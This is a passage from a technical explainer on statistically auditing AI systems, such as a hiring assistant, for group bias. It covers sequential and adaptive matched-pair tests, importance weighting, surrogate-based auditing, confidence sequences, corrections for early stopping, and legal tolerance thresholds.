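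Suppose that 20% of the applications in the running example are borderline. The assistant gives different answers on 40% of the matched pairs made from borderline applications and on 2.5% of the rest, so the overall discordance rate is still 10%. If 65% of the discordant pairs favor group A among both borderline and other applications, the gap is 12 points for borderline applications and 0.75 points for the others, which averages to 3 points. An auditor who sends only borderline applications needs about 216 matched pairs for 80% power, a quarter of the usual 870. The test still needs about 85 discordant pairs, but borderline applications produce them at four times the overall rate.

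However, this auditor has measured a 12-point gap among borderline applications, four times the average gap. Without a correction, a test with adaptive selection can refute only the claim that no kind of application has a gap. Suppose the assistant favored group A by 12 points on borderline applications and group B by 3 points on all the others. Its average gap would be zero, but an auditor who concentrated on borderline applications would probably report a bias toward A, which would be true only of those applications.

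The auditor also has to know which applications are borderline for the system, and a guess can be far off. The same model in *AgentFairBench* approved 93.8% of the loan profiles designed as borderline and 35.7% of those designed as clear rejections. Testing applications that are borderline for the system doesn't guarantee a finding of bias either. A second model, whose weights are public, approved 56.0% of the borderline loan profiles, so many decisions could have changed, but the benchmark found no significant bias in its lending.

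Sending the group B version of an application only if the group A version advanced saves queries but invalidates the test, because every discordant pair the auditor finds will favor A, even in a fair system. Choosing at random which version goes first removes this distortion, but the auditor still finds only half of the discordant pairs and uses more than half of the queries needed to send both versions of every application.

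### Recovering the average gap

An auditor who wants the average gap can oversample borderline applications and correct for it with importance weighting. The auditor multiplies each pair's score by a weight ω, which is the population share of that kind of application divided by its share of the sample. If half of the pairs are borderline instead of 20%, each borderline pair gets a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and every other pair gets 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The weighted scores then have the right average:

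0.5 × 0.4 × 12 + 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.75 = 3 points.

The drawback is that pairs with large weights add a lot of variance. In a system with no gap in any kind of application, the variance of a weighted score is

Σ w²ψ/q,

where *w* is the population share of each kind of application, ψ is its discordance rate and *q* is its share of the sample. The variance is smallest when *q* is proportional to *w*√ψ, which in this example means an even split.

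| Share of pairs that are borderline | Weight of a borderline pair | Weight of any other pair | Pairs needed to detect the average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (random sampling) | 1 | 1 | 870 |
| **50%** | **0.4** | **1.6** | **556** |
| 80% | 0.25 | 4 | 870 |
| 90% | 0.22 | 8 | 1,549 |

The best split saves 36% of the pairs, compared with 75% for the auditor who ignores the average. An auditor who sends 90% borderline applications needs almost twice as many pairs as one who samples at random.

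Chugg and colleagues built these weights into their betting test. The multiplier for each step becomes

1 + λL(ω_A·y_A − ω_B·y_B),

where *y* is 1 if the application advances and 0 if it doesn't, and L is 1 divided by twice the largest possible weight. L keeps the wealth from falling below zero. The auditor may change the selection rule at every step, provided the rule doesn't depend on answers that haven't arrived yet. The expected number of steps is at most on the order of

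(1/κ²) × log(1/(κ²α)), where κ = ΔL.

They describe the penalty for uneven sampling as a factor of roughly 1/L, but in the formula it is 1/L². With the even split above, L is 1/3.2, so the bound is more than ten times as high as for the unweighted test.

The bound is pessimistic, but L does slow the test. With λ capped at ½, the auditor can stake at most 0.16 on a weighted score. Detecting the 3-point gap then takes at least 940 pairs on average, more than the 807 that the best constant stake needs with random sampling. Part of this slowdown is avoidable in a matched-pair audit. Both versions of an application have the same weight, so L could safely be twice as large. With that change and the best stake, the weighted test would need about 560 pairs.

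To calculate the weights, the auditor also needs to know how common each kind of application is. When the auditor has only estimates, Chugg and colleagues scale one group's result down and the other's up to allow for the largest possible error. With the success rates in the running example, an allowance of more than about 3.3% in each direction would cancel the 3-point gap, even if the estimates were exactly right.

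### When random sampling does as well

Some recent methods use a prediction model to help choose queries. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) predicts every answer in advance, favors the cases where the prediction is least certain, and uses importance weights to correct for the prediction errors. The resulting estimate of the average is unbiased however poor the predictions are, but its confidence intervals can miss the true value too often when positive cases are rare. One of the paper's datasets had 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. When the method could check 2.5% of the transactions, its 95% intervals contained the true fraud rate only 64.6% of the time, compared with 92.1% for random sampling.

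Wu and colleagues suspect that the prediction model made the problem worse. It had given 39 of the frauds a probability below 1%, so the method was unlikely to check them. When a sample misses such cases, the estimate is too low and the interval is too narrow. A bias auditor runs the same risk when discordant pairs are rare and some occur where nobody expects them.

Guided selection often does no better than random selection, even when its intervals are reliable. Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, tested an earlier guided method on three real datasets and a synthetic one. Querying at random gave intervals about as narrow as querying where the model was uncertain, and often slightly narrower. Hsu and Shekhar also found that random sampling sometimes beat their adaptive rules. In a betting test, the auditor must bet cautiously if the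 rule gives some questions a very small chance of selection, because an answer to one of those questions would carry a very large weight.

Pair scores are especially hard to predict when the gaps are small. In the running example, an auditor who knew the exact gap for each kind of application could explain only about 2% of the variance in the pair scores. The rest comes from whether a pair is discordant and, if so, in which direction, and knowing the gaps barely helps predict either.

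### BAFA

A more elaborate method, the Bounded Active Fairness Auditor (BAFA), builds on *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) by Tom Yan and Chicheng Zhang. They proposed that the auditor consider every model consistent with the answers received so far. If all those models are about equally fair, the auditor knows enough to stop.

Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, adapted this idea to language models that score text. Their measure of fairness is not the gap in favorable decisions. For each group, they take the probability that the system scores a random positive example above a random negative one, such as a toxic comment above a harmless one. The difference between the two groups' probabilities is the quantity they estimate. BAFA works as follows:

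1. The auditor queries a small starting sample and records the system's scores.
2. The auditor trains two small language models, known as surrogates, to match all the recorded scores to within 0.01. Training pushes one surrogate toward the largest fairness gap that the scores allow and the other toward the smallest.
3. The two gaps are the ends of an uncertainty interval, and its midpoint is the estimate. If the interval is narrow enough, the audit ends.
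4. Otherwise, the auditor queries the 16 inputs on which the surrogates disagree most, with an adjustment that keeps the mix of groups close to that of the full dataset, and returns to step 2.

Hartmann and colleagues tested the method on two datasets, CivilComments (online comments) and Bias in Bios (short biographies). They counted how many queries it took for the average error over 20 runs to first fall below a target. The comparison methods included stratified sampling, which draws inputs at random from each group in fixed proportions.

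| Dataset and target error | BAFA | Surrogates without active selection | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments, 0.02 | 144 | 457 | 5,956 |
| CivilComments, 0.05 | 80 | 137 | 452 |
| Bias in Bios, 0.02 | 340 | 512 | 1,748 |
| Bias in Bios, 0.05 | 148 | 210 | 212 |

The largest reduction, from 5,956 queries to 144, is about 41-fold. The surrogates account for a factor of 13 and adaptive selection for a factor of about 3. The stratified sampling figure of 5,956 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1,268 to 7,652. This was also the easier of the two audits, because the researchers had deliberately trained the comment classifier to be biased, with a gap of 0.14, and had built it from a model closely related to the surrogates.

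The biographies are a more realistic test because the audited system was GPT-4.1-mini with no planted bias. On them, BAFA cut the queries about fivefold at the stricter target, of which adaptive selection contributed only a factor of 1.5. The looser target of 0.05 means little here because the true gap was between 0.02 and 0.045, so an auditor could have met it by guessing zero without sending any queries.

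BAFA doesn't guarantee a false positive rate. The query counts are based on estimation error, which the researchers could calculate only because they knew the true gap. An auditor would have to rely on the uncertainty interval, and Hartmann and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee coverage when the surrogates differ in design from the audited system. The interval contained the true gap in 95% of rounds on CivilComments but in only 33% on Bias in Bios. An auditor who reported a bias whenever the interval excluded zero wouldn't know how often they would flag a fair system. It would be safer to use BAFA to find where a bias might be and then test for it on fresh matched pairs.

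The method also uses 17 to 40 seconds of GPU time per query, mostly to retrain the surrogates, which offsets some of the money saved by making fewer queries. It also assumes that a system's answers to some inputs limit what it could answer to others. Godinot's *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) proves that no strategy for choosing queries can beat random sampling at estimating the gap in favorable decisions if the operator's model is flexible enough to fit any data and the operator may manipulate it.

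### Searching for a failing subgroup

Adaptive selection is better suited to finding out whether a system fails badly anywhere than to estimating its average performance. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* turns that question into two hypotheses. The model's null hypothesis is that the system reaches a minimum score, such as 85% accuracy, in every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of the inputs. Rejecting it means the auditor has found a failing subgroup. The auditor's null hypothesis is that the auditor's search will reach a failing subgroup within a set budget and stay there. Rejecting it means the system has passed this particular audit.

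At each step the auditor picks a suspect subgroup, draws an input from it and bets that the system will do worse than the minimum. The paper compares four e-processes for the model's null hypothesis:

- A likelihood ratio, as in Wald's test, compares the minimum score with one lower score chosen in advance.
- An adaptive likelihood ratio estimates the lower score from earlier answers.
- The other two are versions of these that divide the auditor's starting money among many possible starting times. If the early search goes badly, the auditor loses only part of the money and can still profit after finding the failure.

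The researchers first simulated a system that answers GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions. The system was at least 85% accurate in biology and physics but not in chemistry. They ran each kind of audit 100 times, using at most 250 answers each time. An auditor who knew where the failure lay could confirm it with as few as 15 to 25 answers. Auditors who had to find the failure succeeded most often when they used the adaptive likelihood ratio with divided money. Those who sampled evenly from the known subgroups did much worse, and often passed a failing system because they never concentrated on chemistry.

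The second experiment used a real language model that extracts 28 kinds of information, such as housing stability and substance use, from clinical notes. Its answers matched human annotators' 88% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. Eleven categories fell below the minimum, which was set at 83%. The adaptive auditor learned from the text to concentrate on the weak categories, and the same e-process again had the most power among the adaptive methods.

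Declaring a pass takes longer than finding a failure. A theorem in the paper shows that, before the budget is used up, no anytime-valid test can pass a sound system with probability greater than α. Suppose α is 5%, the budget is 40 answers, and a rule passes half of all sound systems after 20. If a search would settle on a failing subgroup only at the 40th answer, its first 20 answers can look exactly like those from a sound system. The rule would then wrongly declare a pass in half of these audits too, which is far more than α allows.

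The auditor therefore starts betting on a pass only when the budget runs out. If the system is 95% accurate on the inputs the auditor samples and the minimum is 85%, this second bet needs about 60 answers to reach the threshold of 20. With a budget of 40 answers before the second bet, a pass would take about 100 in total.

### Gaps spread evenly over all applications

These numbers are low mainly because the failures are large. In the GPQA simulation with the smallest failure, accuracy in chemistry was 8 to 25 points below the minimum. An auditor who already knows which subgroup to test needs about 16 answers to show that a subgroup with 60% accuracy falls short of 85%. For a subgroup with 82% accuracy, a shortfall of 3 points, the same test needs about 890 answers.

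Choosing queries adaptively can reduce the number needed only if some inputs are more informative than others. Suppose the hiring assistant's whole 3-point gap comes from construction jobs, which make up a tenth of the applications. For those jobs, it favors group A by 30 points and never favors group B. An auditor who knows this needs only about 25 matched pairs. An auditor who suspects that the gap lies in one of ten job families can test each family separately with a Bonferroni correction, which takes about 370 pairs in total. An adaptive search that drops unpromising families early would need fewer than 370.

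If the assistant instead has the same 10% discordance rate and the same 65% tilt for every kind of application, no pair is more informative than any other. The fixed-size audit needs 870 pairs whichever ones the auditor sends, and searching for a more biased family can reduce the chance of detecting the bias. An auditor who divided 870 pairs among the ten families and tested each family separately, with a correction for multiple testing, would miss the bias at least three times out of four. Entering every pair into a single betting test avoids this loss because the wealth grows at the same rate whichever families the pairs come from.

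Many systems probably fall between these extremes, because discordant pairs cluster near the cutoff even when the tilt is the same everywhere. An auditor can find such a cluster with a small pilot. In the example with borderline applications, 20 pilot pairs of each kind would produce about eight discordant pairs among the borderline applications and usually none or one among the rest. But learning which kind has the stronger tilt would take hundreds of pairs, about as many as the audit itself.

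## What can the auditor conclude when sampling stops?

A sequential test limits how often the auditor reports a bias in a fair system. Clients usually also want to know how large a reported bias is and what it means when the audit reports none.

### The size of a reported bias

An audit that stops early on a strong result tends to overstate the gap. The O'Brien–Fleming design for the hiring assistant has five looks and a maximum of 895 matched pairs, and the auditor reports a bias when one group leads by about 19 discordant pairs. At the second look, after 358 pairs, a lead of 19 is a gap of 5.3 points. An audit that stops there overstates the true gap of 3 points, because it stops only if chance has added to group A's lead.

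| How the audit ends | Share of audits | Smallest gap it can report | Average measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias reported after 358 pairs | 8% | 5.3 points | 6.1 points |
| Bias reported after 537 pairs | 26% | 3.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Bias reported after 716 pairs | 28% | 2.7 points | 3.3 points |
| Bias reported after 895 pairs | 19% | 2.1 points | 2.7 points |
| No bias reported after 895 pairs | 20% | – | 1.5 points |

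The measured gap averages 3.3 points over all these audits and 3.7 among those that report a bias. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues, 2022) describes the same pattern in clinical trials. Estimates tend to be too high in trials that stop early and too low in trials that continue, and the error is usually larger the earlier the trial stops. The paper also notes that statisticians disagree about how much this matters, and some argue that early stopping doesn't materially distort the estimates. Researchers have studied the problem less than false positives, according to US Food and Drug Administration guidance quoted in *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I* (2021).

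Suppose an audit stops at the third look, after 537 pairs, with 54 discordant pairs that split 38 to 16. The measured gap is 22/537, or 4.1 points. The statistician John Whitehead proposed one correction, which is to report the true gap at which this design would give an average estimate of 4.1 points. Here that is about 3.8 points. The correction reduces the average error over all possible audits but doesn't eliminate it, and even with the correction, an audit that stopped at the second look would usually report too large a gap.

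An estimate using only the pairs sent after the decision to stop is unbiased, because those pairs did not affect the decision. But if the auditor sent the remaining 358 pairs to get this estimate, it would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the audit would not have saved any queries.

Robertson and colleagues recommend choosing the correction before the trial begins. In their simulations, several corrected estimates agreed on average but differed noticeably in individual trials, so a researcher who chose a correction afterwards could pick the most convenient estimate.

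Anyone who combines several audits should include those that stopped early. If many auditors tested the hiring assistant with this design, the audits that ran to 895 pairs would show an average gap of 2.1 points. Adding up the leads from all the audits and dividing by the total number of pairs would give 3.0 points, as Wald's equation predicts.

Early stopping also affects results that the auditor didn't use to decide when to stop. If the assistant gives each applicant a rating as well as a decision, the gap in ratings will probably also look too large, because ratings and decisions are correlated. For results unrelated to the stopping decision, the auditor may have too little data. Robertson and colleagues cite a trial of vitamin E in premature babies that stopped about halfway because the treatment reduced bleeding in the brain. A later review found that vitamin E raised the risk of sepsis,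 which the trial had not detected.

### Intervals that allow for early stopping

The ordinary 95% confidence interval for the audit that stopped at 537 pairs runs from 1.4 to 6.8 points, but it assumes that the auditor planned from the start to stop there. A stage-adjusted interval replaces the usual 1.96 standard errors with the threshold for that look, here 2.63, and runs from 0.5 to 7.7 points. Arviv and colleagues adjust their intervals in a similar way, using Pocock's thresholds. The method works because an adjusted interval misses the true gap only if the measured and true gaps differ by more than the threshold for that look, and the design keeps the probability of that happening at any of the five looks at 5%.

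This protection covers only the planned looks. A confidence sequence covers every possible stopping time. It is a series of intervals, one after each pair, that all contain the true gap at once with 95% probability. Hsu and Shekhar describe how to build one from bets. For every possible gap *m*, the auditor runs a separate betting game against the claim that the gap is exactly *m*, with the multiplier

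1 + λ(*d* − *m*),

where *d* is the pair's score of +1, −1 or 0 and λ is the stake. If *m* is the true gap, the average multiplier is 1, so by Ville's inequality the wealth in that game has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The interval consists of all the values of *m* whose wealth is still below 20. The same answers serve for every game, so the extra games cost computing time but no queries.

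Because the intervals are all correct together, the auditor can report the range they share, which never widens as the audit continues. If they ever share no values, the gap has probably changed during the audit, perhaps because the provider updated the model.

A well-tuned confidence sequence extends about 3.0 to 3.3 standard errors on each side over a wide range of sample sizes. It needs two to three times as many pairs as an ordinary interval to reach the same width. The estimate at its center still tends to be too high after an early stop.

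### When the audit finds nothing

Suppose the auditor's money runs out after 400 matched pairs, of which 40 are discordant and split 22 to 18. No test detects a bias. But a confidence sequence at that point runs from roughly −4 to 6 points, which includes zero (a perfectly fair assistant), the 3-point gap of the running example, and larger gaps. The auditor can conclude only that the audit was too small to distinguish between these possibilities.

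A much larger audit can show that the gap is smaller than a stated tolerance, δ, but not that it is exactly zero, because every interval has some width. The auditor needs to show that the gap is below δ before calling any system fair. This reverses the burden of proof, since the auditor starts from the claim that the gap exceeds δ and has to collect enough evidence to reject it.

A single confidence sequence gives three possible verdicts on a tolerance:

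- **Above the limit:** the whole interval lies above δ or below −δ.
- **Within the limit:** the whole interval lies between −δ and δ.
- **Undecided:** the interval includes δ or −δ.

The auditor can reach a wrong verdict only if an interval misses the true gap. The chance of a wrong verdict is therefore at most 5%, however often the auditor checks, and testing both claims requires no further correction.

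The next table applies a 2-point tolerance to the hiring assistant and to a second system with a gap of 0.5 points. Both have a discordance rate of 10%, and the table assumes each measured gap equals the true one. The intervals are approximate and use a confidence sequence tuned to be narrowest, relative to the standard error, at about 4,000 pairs.

| Matched pairs | True gap of 3 points | Verdict | True gap of 0.5 points | Verdict |
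|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.3 to 6.3 | Undecided | −2.8 to 3.8 | Undecided |
| 2,000 | 0.8 to 5.2 | Undecided | −1.7 to 2.7 | Undecided |
| 6,000 | 1.8 to 4.2 | Undecided | −0.7 to 1.7 | Within |
| 12,000 | 2.1 to 3.9 | Above | −0.4 to 1.4 | Within |

After 2,000 pairs, the auditor can already report that the hiring assistant favors group A, because the interval excludes zero. The auditor needs several times as many pairs to determine whether the gap exceeds 2 points. If the auditor publishes the interval, readers can apply a different tolerance and the error guarantee still holds.

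An auditor who wants only to detect violations can use the tolerance test from Chugg and colleagues. The auditor splits the starting wealth between two games, one betting that group A is ahead by more than δ and the other betting that group B is. With each game's wealth scaled to start at 1, the auditor reports a violation if either reaches 2/α, which is 40 at the 5% level.

The stakes in this test must never be negative, although the range that Chugg and colleagues give allows negative values. A negative stake is a bet that the gap is below the limit, so it gains wealth on a system that complies. With a 2-point tolerance and a constant stake of −0.2, an auditor of a fair system would typically reach a wealth of 40 after about 1,900 pairs and report a violation.

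### The distance to the limit

When the auditor tests against a tolerance, the number of pairs needed depends on the distance between the true gap and the tolerance. This table gives the number needed for 80% power with a fixed-size test at 10% discordance and a tolerance of 2 points.

| True gap | Distance to the limit | Correct verdict | Matched pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 points | Within | 2,620 |
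| 1 point | 1 point | Within | 7,800 |
| 1.5 points | 0.5 points | Within | 31,300 |
| 2 points | 0 | Within, exactly at the limit | No number is enough |
| 2.5 points | 0.5 points | Above | 31,300 |
| 3 points | 1 point | Above | 7,800 |
| 5 points | 3 points | Above | 860 |

The hiring assistant's 3-point gap takes 870 pairs to distinguish from zero but about 7,800 to distinguish from 2 points, almost the same as the 7,850 needed to distinguish a 1-point gap from zero. The perfectly fair system needs a few hundred more pairs than its distance from 2 points alone would require, because the auditor has to rule out a 2-point gap in each direction.

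A sequential audit can finish quickly when the system is far from the limit, but it still needs many queries when the system is close to it. A rule that sets a tolerance should therefore specify what happens when an audit ends without a verdict. If undecided systems pass, operators benefit from small audits. If they fail, operators have a reason to pay for larger audits, but some compliant systems will fail too.

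### Limits in actual rules

The four-fifths rule, the best-known numerical limit in US employment law, limits the ratio between selection rates rather than the difference. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) states that federal enforcement agencies will generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In the running example, group B's rate of 43.5% is 94% of group A's 46.5%, so the assistant is well within the limit. With group A's rate at 46.5%, the rule allows a gap of up to 9.3 percentage points, but it allows a much smaller gap when success is rare. The 3.2-point gap in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment violates the rule because applications with Black-coded names received about two-thirds as many callbacks as those with White-coded names.

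A matched-pair audit can test the ratio by giving each pair 0.8 points if the A version advances and subtracting 1 point if the B version does. The average score is above zero only if B's rate is less than four-fifths of A's. Fewer than 200 pairs would be enough to show that the hiring assistant meets this limit. But the rule concerns the selection rates of real applicants, who may differ in qualifications, whereas matched pairs measure only the effect of the group. Meeting the limit is also not a complete defense, because smaller differences can count as adverse impact if they are statistically and practically significant.

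The rule may not last, because it belongs to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) plans to rescind. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule rescinding the guidelines in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but according to National Law Review the agency had not yet issued one. The EEOC's withdrawal would not bind other agencies. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has already removed the guidelines from its own hiring regulations, citing a Justice Department opinion of June 9, 2026 that they are unlawful.

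Colorado drafted a limit closer to δ for life insurers. Under the 2023 draft, which the law firm Troutman Pepper (2023) reproduces, an insurer would check approval rates by race or ethnicity and would have to test further if they differed significantly and by at least 5 percentage points. The state has not adopted the draft. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, insurers don't yet have to describe such testing in their annual reports because the regulator hasn't issued the testing standards. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* gave the same reason for not requiring it in reports due in December 2024.

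The draft also treats a non-significant result as a pass, which gives insurers a reason to use small samples. Suppose an insurer approves 85% of one group and 80% of another, a gap at the 5-point limit. With 200 applicants in each group, the difference would not be significant about three times in four, and the insurer would not have to test further.

### A sequential audit with a 5-point tolerance

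In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) tested this kind of audit on small neural networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The data came from a 2018 census survey of California and from Adult, an older dataset that fairness researchers often use. The audits compared men and women, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points.

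The audits used separate people from each group rather than matched pairs, so the measured gaps include real differences in income between men and women as well as any bias in the model.

The test is a generalized likelihood-ratio test. After each answer, the auditor finds the pair of approval rates that best fits the results so far among all pairs more than 5 points apart, and the best-fitting pair among those at most 5 points apart. (Approval here means a prediction of high income.) The score is

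Λ = log(best likelihood with a gap above δ / best likelihood with a gap of at most δ).

If the measured gap is above 5 points, the measured rates fit the results best, and the best-fitting compliant rates are exactly 5 points apart. The score is then positive, and it grows as the results become harder to reconcile with compliance. If the measured gap is below 5 points, the score is negative. The auditor reports a violation if the score rises to 2.77 and compliance if it falls to −1.56. If the score reaches neither threshold within 4,000 queries, or before the auditor runs out of people to query, the verdict is undecided.

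For each dataset, the researchers trained two models, one thoroughly and one briefly. They audited each model 20 times, with the people in a different random order each time. In the first four rows of the table, the measure is the gap in approval rates. In the last four, it is equal opportunity, which compares approval rates only among people who really earn more than $50,000.

| Audit | True gap | Average queries | Correct | Wrong | Undecided |
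|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, Adult, thorough | 17.2 points | 191 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Approval, Adult, brief | 17.1 points | 215 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Approval, California, thorough | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| Approval, California, brief | 8.9 points | 2,412 | 14 | 0 | 6 |
| Equal opportunity, California, thorough | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 14 | 0 | 6 |
| Equal opportunity, California, brief | 0.9 points | 1,257 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
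| Equal opportunity, Adult, thorough | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Equal opportunity, Adult, brief | 8.2 points | 2,492 | 6 | 0 | 14 |

The 17-point gap took 191 queries on average and the 9-point gap took 2,349, about twelve times as many. The gaps exceed the tolerance by 12 and 4 points, so under the inverse-square law alone the factor would be about eight. The average of 2,349 includes five audits that used all 4,000 queries without reaching a verdict. The other 15 averaged about 1,800.

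Most of the equal-opportunity audits of the Adult models ended undecided. Both models exceeded the tolerance by only about 3 points, and only 3,362 people in the Adult test data earned more than $50,000. An auditor who needs each person's true outcome can run out of suitable people while there is still money in the budget.

Pitsiorlas and colleagues also tested whether an auditor needs fewer queries when the system returns more than a yes or no. Some systems return a score between 0 and 1, and others return the logit, the raw number from which the model computes that score. For the approval gap in the thoroughly trained California model, the average number of queries fell from 2,349 with decisions alone to 2,157 with scores and 708 with logits. For the corresponding Adult model, it fell from 191 with decisions alone to 94 with scores and 77 with logits.

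The results for equal opportunity were mixed. Scores cut the queries for the two compliant California models by more than half, but audits of these models using logits were typically undecided. For the Adult models, neither scores nor logits helped reliably.

These audits compare average scores or logits instead of decisions. A gap of 5 percentage points in decisions doesn't correspond to any fixed gap in logits, so Pitsiorlas and colleagues had to set a separate tolerance. If that tolerance was effectively stricter, violations would be quicker to find and compliance slower to confirm, which is the pattern in the California results. The threefold saving may therefore come partly from the change in tolerance.

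A fixed-size comparison that used the full budget was correct in 95% to 100% of runs for every model, while the sequential test was correct in 20% to 100%. Most of this difference comes from counting undecided audits as errors. Of the 160 sequential audits in the table, 111 gave the correct verdict, 47 were undecided and two were wrong. The fixed-size comparison also gave two wrong verdicts in 160 runs, but it had no undecided option. For equal opportunity on Adult, it was almost certain to be correct because it used all 3,362 eligible people, and the researchers had defined the correct answer by the gap among those same people.

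### Why the borrowed thresholds carry no guarantee

The thresholds of 2.77 and −1.56 come from Wald's formulas with α = 5% and β = 20%. Those formulas don't cover a generalized likelihood-ratio test, because it fits the rates to the results, so a few lucky answers can raise the score quickly.

Suppose the auditor alternates between groups, and the first five answers are three approvals for group A and two rejections for group B. Approval rates of 100% and 0% fit these answers perfectly. Among rates only 5 points apart, 63% and 58% fit best, and they give the answers a probability of about 4.4%. The score is −log(0.044), or 3.1, which is already above the threshold of 2.77. If a perfectly fair system approves half of all applicants, the first five answers will split completely by group, in either direction, 6.25% of the time. The false positive rate therefore passes 5% within five queries,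 and any later false reports add to it.

Pitsiorlas and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds are working rules without exact error guarantees. Their test was wrong twice, both times flagging a violation in a model whose gap was under 1 point. Two errors in 20 runs are too few to establish the error rate, but they are the kind we would expect from thresholds without exact guarantees. An auditor could simulate the test on systems exactly at the limit and raise the thresholds until the error rates are acceptable, or use a confidence sequence, which needs no such adjustment.

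### One last draw when the money runs out

If the audit's budget runs out before a betting test reaches a decision, the auditor can still use the random draw that Chugg and colleagues allow to decide whether to report bias. With α = 2.5% and a final wealth of 8, the chance of reporting bias is 8 × 2.5% = 20%.

The draw keeps the overall chance of a false report at or below α, because the chance of a report is never more than α times the final wealth, which averages at most 1 when the system is fair. This limit also covers audits in which the wealth reached 1/α earlier. For an auditor who always stakes 0.3 and stops after 870 pairs, the draw raises the power to detect the 3-point gap from about 67% to a little over 70%.

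The auditor can draw the random number only once. With a wealth of 8, a second draw would raise the chance of a report from 20% to 36%, and the error guarantee would fail. If the draw fails, the auditor also can't collect more pairs and continue betting as before. Chugg and colleagues therefore advise delaying the draw if more data might arrive. To prevent disputes, the auditor and the operator can agree in advance on a public source for the random number.

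### What an audit report must state

Readers can't interpret a result without knowing how the auditor planned to stop. Suppose an audit reports a z-score of 2.50 after 537 pairs. If the auditor planned a single test at that size, the threshold is 1.96 and the result is a finding. It is also a finding at any look of Pocock's five-look design, where the threshold is 2.41, but not at the third look of the O'Brien–Fleming design, where it is 2.63. If the auditor tested 50 attributes, even a single planned test of each would need a score of 3.29.

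The report therefore has to give the planned maximum number of pairs, the number and timing of the looks, and the rule for stopping, including any futility stop. It should list every attribute and system tested, along with any sessions the auditor abandoned or restarted. If the plan changed during the audit, the report needs to say when it changed and whether the auditor had seen the results by then. An auditor who used a random draw should publish the number drawn and the wealth at that point.

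For the audit that stopped at its third look, a short statement would be enough:

- **Plan:** one attribute, tested in both directions at the 5% level; a maximum of 895 independent matched pairs; looks every 179 pairs; O'Brien–Fleming thresholds; no futility stop; a tolerance of 2 points.
- **Result:** stopped after 537 pairs (1,074 queries), with 54 discordant pairs that split 38 to 16 in favor of group A.
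- **Size of the gap:** 4.1 points as measured and 3.8 after correction for early stopping, with a stage-adjusted interval from 0.5 to 7.7 points.
- **Verdict:** the assistant favors group A, but whether the gap exceeds the 2-point tolerance is undecided.
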